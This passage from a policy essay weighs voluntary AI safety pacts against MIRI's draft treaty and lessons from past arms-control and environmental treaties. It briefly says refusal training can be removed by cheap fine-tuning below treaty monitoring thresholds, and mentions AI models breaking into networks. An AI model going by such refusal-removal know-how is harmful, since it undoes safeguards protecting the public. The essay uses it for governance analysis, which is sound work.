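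MIRI's treaty would prohibit anyone from training a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b today, because training it took about 5 × 10^24 operations. But OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, and it runs on a single H100, well below the 16 that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already released, and they would ban only large modifications.

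Small modifications can be enough to make a model dangerous. Researchers have trained away a model's refusals with far fewer than 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), so further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. The draft's monitoring begins at a level more than 2,000 times higher.

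Even if inspectors could see the computer, they would have trouble recognising misuse. People defending a network and people breaking into one may ask a model the same questions, and the chips do the same kind of work and draw the same power. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the questions and find out who owned the target network, which would mean closely monitoring ordinary users.

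An attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's simulated network costs so little that a register of large data centres wouldn't help inspectors detect one run with a downloaded model.

Models that stay on a developer's computers are easier to check, because a treaty could let inspectors confirm that the developer was monitoring requests. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already monitor use, though it is unclear how thoroughly. For an open model, the last good opportunity to check it comes before the developer publishes the weights. The testing rule is therefore better suited to addressing misuse than a limit on training, provided it also applies before publication, though it would not affect copies that people already have.

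MIRI's proposed treaty would reduce misuse mainly by stopping developers from training stronger models. That would have helped more in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published the proposal. Developers have since trained models that can break into well-defended networks, and a freeze would leave those models in use. Scher and colleagues anticipated the problem, warning that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

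### Comparing the pacts with a treaty

The table compares the two American pacts with the EU's Code of Practice and MIRI's draft. The draft's column describes what its articles would do if governments adopted them unchanged.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | EU Code of Practice | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Still stand, on the most natural reading | Signed September 2026 | Published July 2025 | Proposal only |
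| Obligation | None in law | None in law | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law | Binding on states that join |
| Precision | Low | Low, apart from the deadlines added in December | Detailed on procedure; companies set their own risk thresholds | High on computing limits, lower on banned research |
| Delegation | None | Low: an auditor reports but cannot rule on a breach | High: the European Commission can test models and rule on breaches of the Act | High for most members; the US and China keep vetoes |
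| Parties | 16 companies | Six companies | Companies that sign; the Act also covers those that don't | States, which must control all their developers |
| Misuse coverage | Tests for biological and cyber risks | Monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Companies must assess and reduce biological and cyber risks | Indirect: prevents stronger models but leaves existing ones in use |
| Verification | Companies' own reports | An auditor that the company engages | Reports to the EU's AI Office, backed by powers to investigate | Chip registers, resident inspectors and intelligence |
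| Penalty | None | None | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Exit | A company can leave without legal penalty | A company can leave without legal penalty | A company can leave the Code, but the Act still applies if it sells in the EU | 12 months' notice, then the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |

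Voluntary pacts are usually weaker than treaties because companies can make promises only for themselves. The 2026 accord does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, so a signatory has good reason to promise only what it can do alone without losing ground to competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only one American company paused, its rivals would catch up even sooner, because the closest ones are also American.

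A treaty between the United States and China would deal with much of that problem, but developers in other countries would not be bound unless their governments joined. Scher and colleagues think the closest of these developers would probably need a couple of years to catch up, which leaves time to bring in more countries, though the treaty would eventually need them.

Governments can also require things that companies can't require of one another. Google can't send inspectors into a data centre in Shenzhen or make a rival disclose its training code, but two governments could agree to give each other that access. A treaty might therefore lead to stricter inspections than a pact, because each country would get access in return for opening its records. A company that opened its records alone would reveal its secrets and get nothing back.

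The consequences of leaving also differ. A company can leave the accord at any time and keep its chips, staff and models. Under MIRI's draft, a country that left would lose the means to train a frontier model, though a powerful country might not hand over its data centres.

However, the draft has an unfair advantage in this table because nobody has had to agree to it. In a negotiation, governments would probably raise the computing limits, exempt military sites and weaken the inspections. California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, even though it needed only one state's consent. It would be fairer to compare the accord with treaties that governments have signed, only one of which deals specifically with AI.

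### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five signatories have done so, at least three of them members of the Council. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. In the United States, ratifying a treaty normally takes the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

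The convention would do little about frontier models even in states that ratify it. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its rules apply most directly to governments' own use of AI. Countries must also address the risks from private companies, but may choose how. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Most research and development is exempt until a system is in use.

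Countries must assess and reduce risks to human rights, which could include the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. But the convention does not set a computing limit, specify any tests or provide for inspections. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. On paper, the convention is more legally binding than the 2026 accord, but the accord's audits would affect a developer sooner.

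After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced something much smaller, a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the separate statements the two governments issued. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or obliges either country to report one.

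The channel therefore places no binding limit on anyone's AI, but it could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before anyone there concluded it was an attack. Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the steps the two governments could take now to prepare for a treaty.

There is little sign so far that the channel will lead to a treaty. A few days after the summit, Trump said of working with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," the Associated Press reported. When he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders passed up an obvious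 opportunity, though this is weak evidence about the channel because Russia is not part of it.

Larger groups of countries have issued declarations, which are not binding either. Twenty-eight signatories backed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, which was held in Britain in 2023 and focused on safety. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, and so endorses the approach the White House took with the accord that September.

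On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a new agreement called the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

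The proposal binds nobody. Burnham has spoken of international principles, which suggests a political declaration more than a treaty. Such a declaration could be more useful than the accord if it set a common standard for the independent checks or got governments to tell one another about incidents. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept the wording.

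## Do binding treaties work better than informal agreements?

Signed treaties have a worse record than most people would expect. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first review to pool the field's statistical evidence. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

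Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The only design feature that seemed to help in these areas was an enforcement mechanism, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. If the same holds for companies, that is discouraging for the 2026 accord, which provides for oversight but no penalties.

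There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the review. Countries choose which treaties to join, so it faces the same selection effect as studies of pollution schemes. In 2005, Jana von Stein suggested that a treaty may mostly attract governments that already intended to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract such governments and still constrain them, but they agreed that the bias is a real problem. The bias can also make a treaty look harmful. The review links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. Almost every country has joined the children's convention, so there are very few non-members to compare.

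Pooling the results also obscures the size of each treaty's effect. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. Suppose one treaty cuts child labour by 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty of 0.25, and another cuts it by 10 points, with an uncertainty of 5. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second only 2, although the second may have helped ten times as many children. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

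The review's main limitation for choosing between a treaty and a pact, though, is that it compares treaties with no treaty rather than with informal agreements. One indirect clue is that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the negotiations and publicity, which an informal agreement can also involve.

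Informal agreements often fail as well. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from places that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most of the well-placed people researchers consulted in four high-income countries had seen no significant policy change as a direct result of the code. Researchers had heard much the same after eleven months. Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of the leading theories about when states should keep an agreement informal, so case studies are the next best evidence.

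### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It is legally binding, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach in 1992.

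President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 in a statement that was not legally binding, and the United States destroyed its stocks before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union broke the convention even though it was legally binding. Nixon's promise was easier to keep because his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

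Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The prospects for a new agreement have not improved much. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on DNA screening, calls binding treaties the strongest tool available but expects governments to struggle to agree on new obligations.

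The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the verification system that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their stockpiles and weapons factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations and watch the destruction. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The last of it, in Kentucky, was destroyed by July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

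Syria showed the weakness of a system that starts from a country's own declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took them away for destruction. But the government had kept some back and went on using chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021.

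Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice. No member has ever done so, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Inspectors established that Syria had used chemical weapons, but other governments had to decide how to respond. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, lists responses to confirmed violations among the subjects that need more research.

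Inspections are probably only part of the reason for the difference between the two treaties. A few thousand tonnes of nerve agent are much easier to count than a freezer of bacteria. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles already wanted to get rid of old weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect. Inspectors probably helped by giving each side confidence that the other was destroying its weapons too.

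### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful treaty. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is recovering. Many of these chemicals also warm the planet, so *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) credits the treaty with limiting global warming too.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop trading the chemicals it controlled with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers and many of its customers. From 1990, rich members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Together these measures made joining more attractive than staying out, and every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

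The treaty was also cheap to obey. A few companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue, and they could develop and sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, some researchers describe ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests were closely aligned.

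Cheating was also fairly easy to detect, although the protocol has no inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They used air measurements to trace the emissions to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

Frontier AI has one of these advantages, because governments could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside a treaty, as MIRI's draft proposes. But a developer that gave up its most capable model would have no equally profitable substitute to sell, and scientists could not detect misuse of a downloaded model by measuring the atmosphere.

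### What good compliance can hide

By the early 1990s many scholars had concluded that countries usually keep their treaties, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They attributed most violations to ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or economic shocks, and so favored clarifying the rules and offering help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that this conclusion ignores how governments choose their treaties. Governments may keep their treaties because they sign only those that require little. To illustrate, they imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds that the orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept rehearsing. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

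They argue that the important feature of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries have tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more for a while if it cheats and the other does not. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts get deeper.

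The history of trade fits this well. When countries created the World Trade Organization, they cut trade barriers much more deeply and made retaliation against violators more automatic. Arms control before the end of the Cold War was often shallow. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let each superpower increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, close to what each already planned.

Downs and colleagues put the Montreal Protocol in the shallow group too, because most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. That label seems fair for the original text, which required a cut of only half by the late 1990s. It is less convincing for the later amendments, which mandated a complete phase-out and covered developing countries whose use of CFCs was growing.

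The 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles is harder for their argument to explain, because it was deep but had no formal penalties. They reply that it is hard to say what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty, because its political system was about to disappear. This reply risks explaining away every exception. However, the treaty did let each side inspect the other's sites, and either side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated, which would have been a kind of punishment.

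The same test works on promises by companies:

| Promise | How far it went beyond existing practice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | A short way for the first seven companies, further for those that joined later | The first seven scored well above the next eight in the study by Wang and colleagues |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Not at all for the three developers that had one, some way for the rest | The leading American developers published one, and several other signatories did not |
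| Seoul: stop if a model's risks are intolerable | A long way, if a company ever had to do it | Four leading developers weakened their own versions of the promise |
| 2026 accord: hire an external auditor | About a year ahead of the audits that Illinois will require | Due by 31 December 2026 |

Companies kept the promises that were easy to keep and rewrote the one that might have been very hard to keep, which is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict. Four promises are too few to prove the theory. If the theory is right, even all six signatories hiring an auditor on time would be only weak evidence that they would keep a harder promise. A much better test will come if an auditor finds a serious flaw just before a profitable launch.

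### The case for keeping an agreement informal

Governments often choose weak promises when they could make stronger ones. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that countries choose non-binding agreements, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, when this makes their promises less credible. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that a treaty gains credibility because a country stakes its reputation on it. An informal agreement is more ambiguous, which can help parties that want to move quickly, change the terms later or avoid a fight over ratification.

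Informal agreements can be reached faster than treaties, and speed can matter a great deal. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed it in 1991. That September, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and invited Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. But neither could inspect the other's work, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished. Both leaders also had their own reasons to act, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and its weapons might have fallen into the wrong hands.

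Treaty talks can also take years and produce little. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they needed a binding pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025, but left a central part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, for later negotiation. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the pandemic treaty's contents as mostly "generic pandemic-stopping stuff". If an AI treaty had taken four years to negotiate and were ready now, talks would have started before or around the release of GPT-4, and the first drafts would have dealt with models that no longer matter.

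Some treaties can be updated without a new round of ratification. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. An AI treaty could let a technical body update tests in a similar way. Governments would first have to trust that body, so this flexibility would take longer to arrange than in a voluntary pact.

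Parties may also promise more when a breach would not be illegal. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to have a target but not to meet it, and nearly every country joined. AI developers likewise agreed in Seoul to stop work on a model if they could not control its risks. Their lawyers would probably have opposed that commitment in a contract. A law such as SB 53 similarly gives a company reason to write a vaguer framework. But a promise that is not legally binding may also be easy to drop, as the Seoul promise was.

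A binding treaty can also help its members defend their own laws. When a tobacco company challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets before an international tribunal, Uruguay cited the WHO's tobacco treaty in its defence and won. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* considers the treaty very important in that case. A voluntary pact would be much less useful to a government defending an AI law against a similar challenge, because companies could point out that the pact was never meant to be law. However, the same article warns that treaty negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable text, and that any benefits come late.

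### Does a weak pact delay a stronger one?

David Sacks argued for relying on companies about two weeks before the signing. He said that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if necessary, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. He considered this a basic duty and thought the companies should not bargain for exemptions from antitrust or liability law in return. He also thought people were exaggerating the danger, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

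Sacks was arguing against government intervention in general, before the accord existed, but his argument also applies to treaties. If developers already have a duty to make safe products, they have no reason to wait for Washington and Beijing to agree on one. The wait might also be very long, given Trump's reluctance to work with China. With no treaty on offer, a pact that gets auditors into six companies is an improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended it as "much better than nothing" and said that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

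Sacks did support one form of regulation. He told his interviewer that standards for transparency and audits would be a good idea as long as the auditors were truly independent and not cosy with any AI company. The accord falls short of that standard because it does not define independence.

The main objection to accepting a voluntary pact is that it may make stronger rules less likely. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to decide the scope of their own oversight. The accord also gives politicians an excuse not to regulate and may cause voters to lose interest. Companies that have built their compliance teams around a weak standard have an incentive to defend it.

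Critics of AI pacts fear that voluntary commitments will reduce support for stricter government rules, and there is some experimental evidence for this effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) surveyed the American public, activists and government officials, and found that modest voluntary action by companies can reduce such support. Its examples were environmental, and it measured survey answers rather than votes in Congress.

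Some voluntary arrangements have led to binding rules, and others have not. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary system for trade in dangerous chemicals and pesticides, under which exporters sought the importing country's consent. Governments adopted a binding treaty based on that system in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. DNA screening in the United States, however, has been largely voluntary since 2010, and the one attempt to attach a real consequence to it has stalled. The European car makers' promise did lead to an EU law, but only after 11 years.

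The record on AI is just as mixed. Federal pacts since 2023 have not led to a federal law, although the first of them anticipated one. Three states and the EU have legislated anyway, and their laws build on the companies' voluntary frameworks. The senators who blocked the mandatory bill on the day of the signing might well have opposed it even without the accord. The White House is considering whether to make the accord's terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

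A pact is probably more likely to lead to a law if outsiders can see it fail, as they could when the car makers fell behind their target. But the accord's signatories could fail to keep their promises on biological risk without producing any figure a legislator could use.
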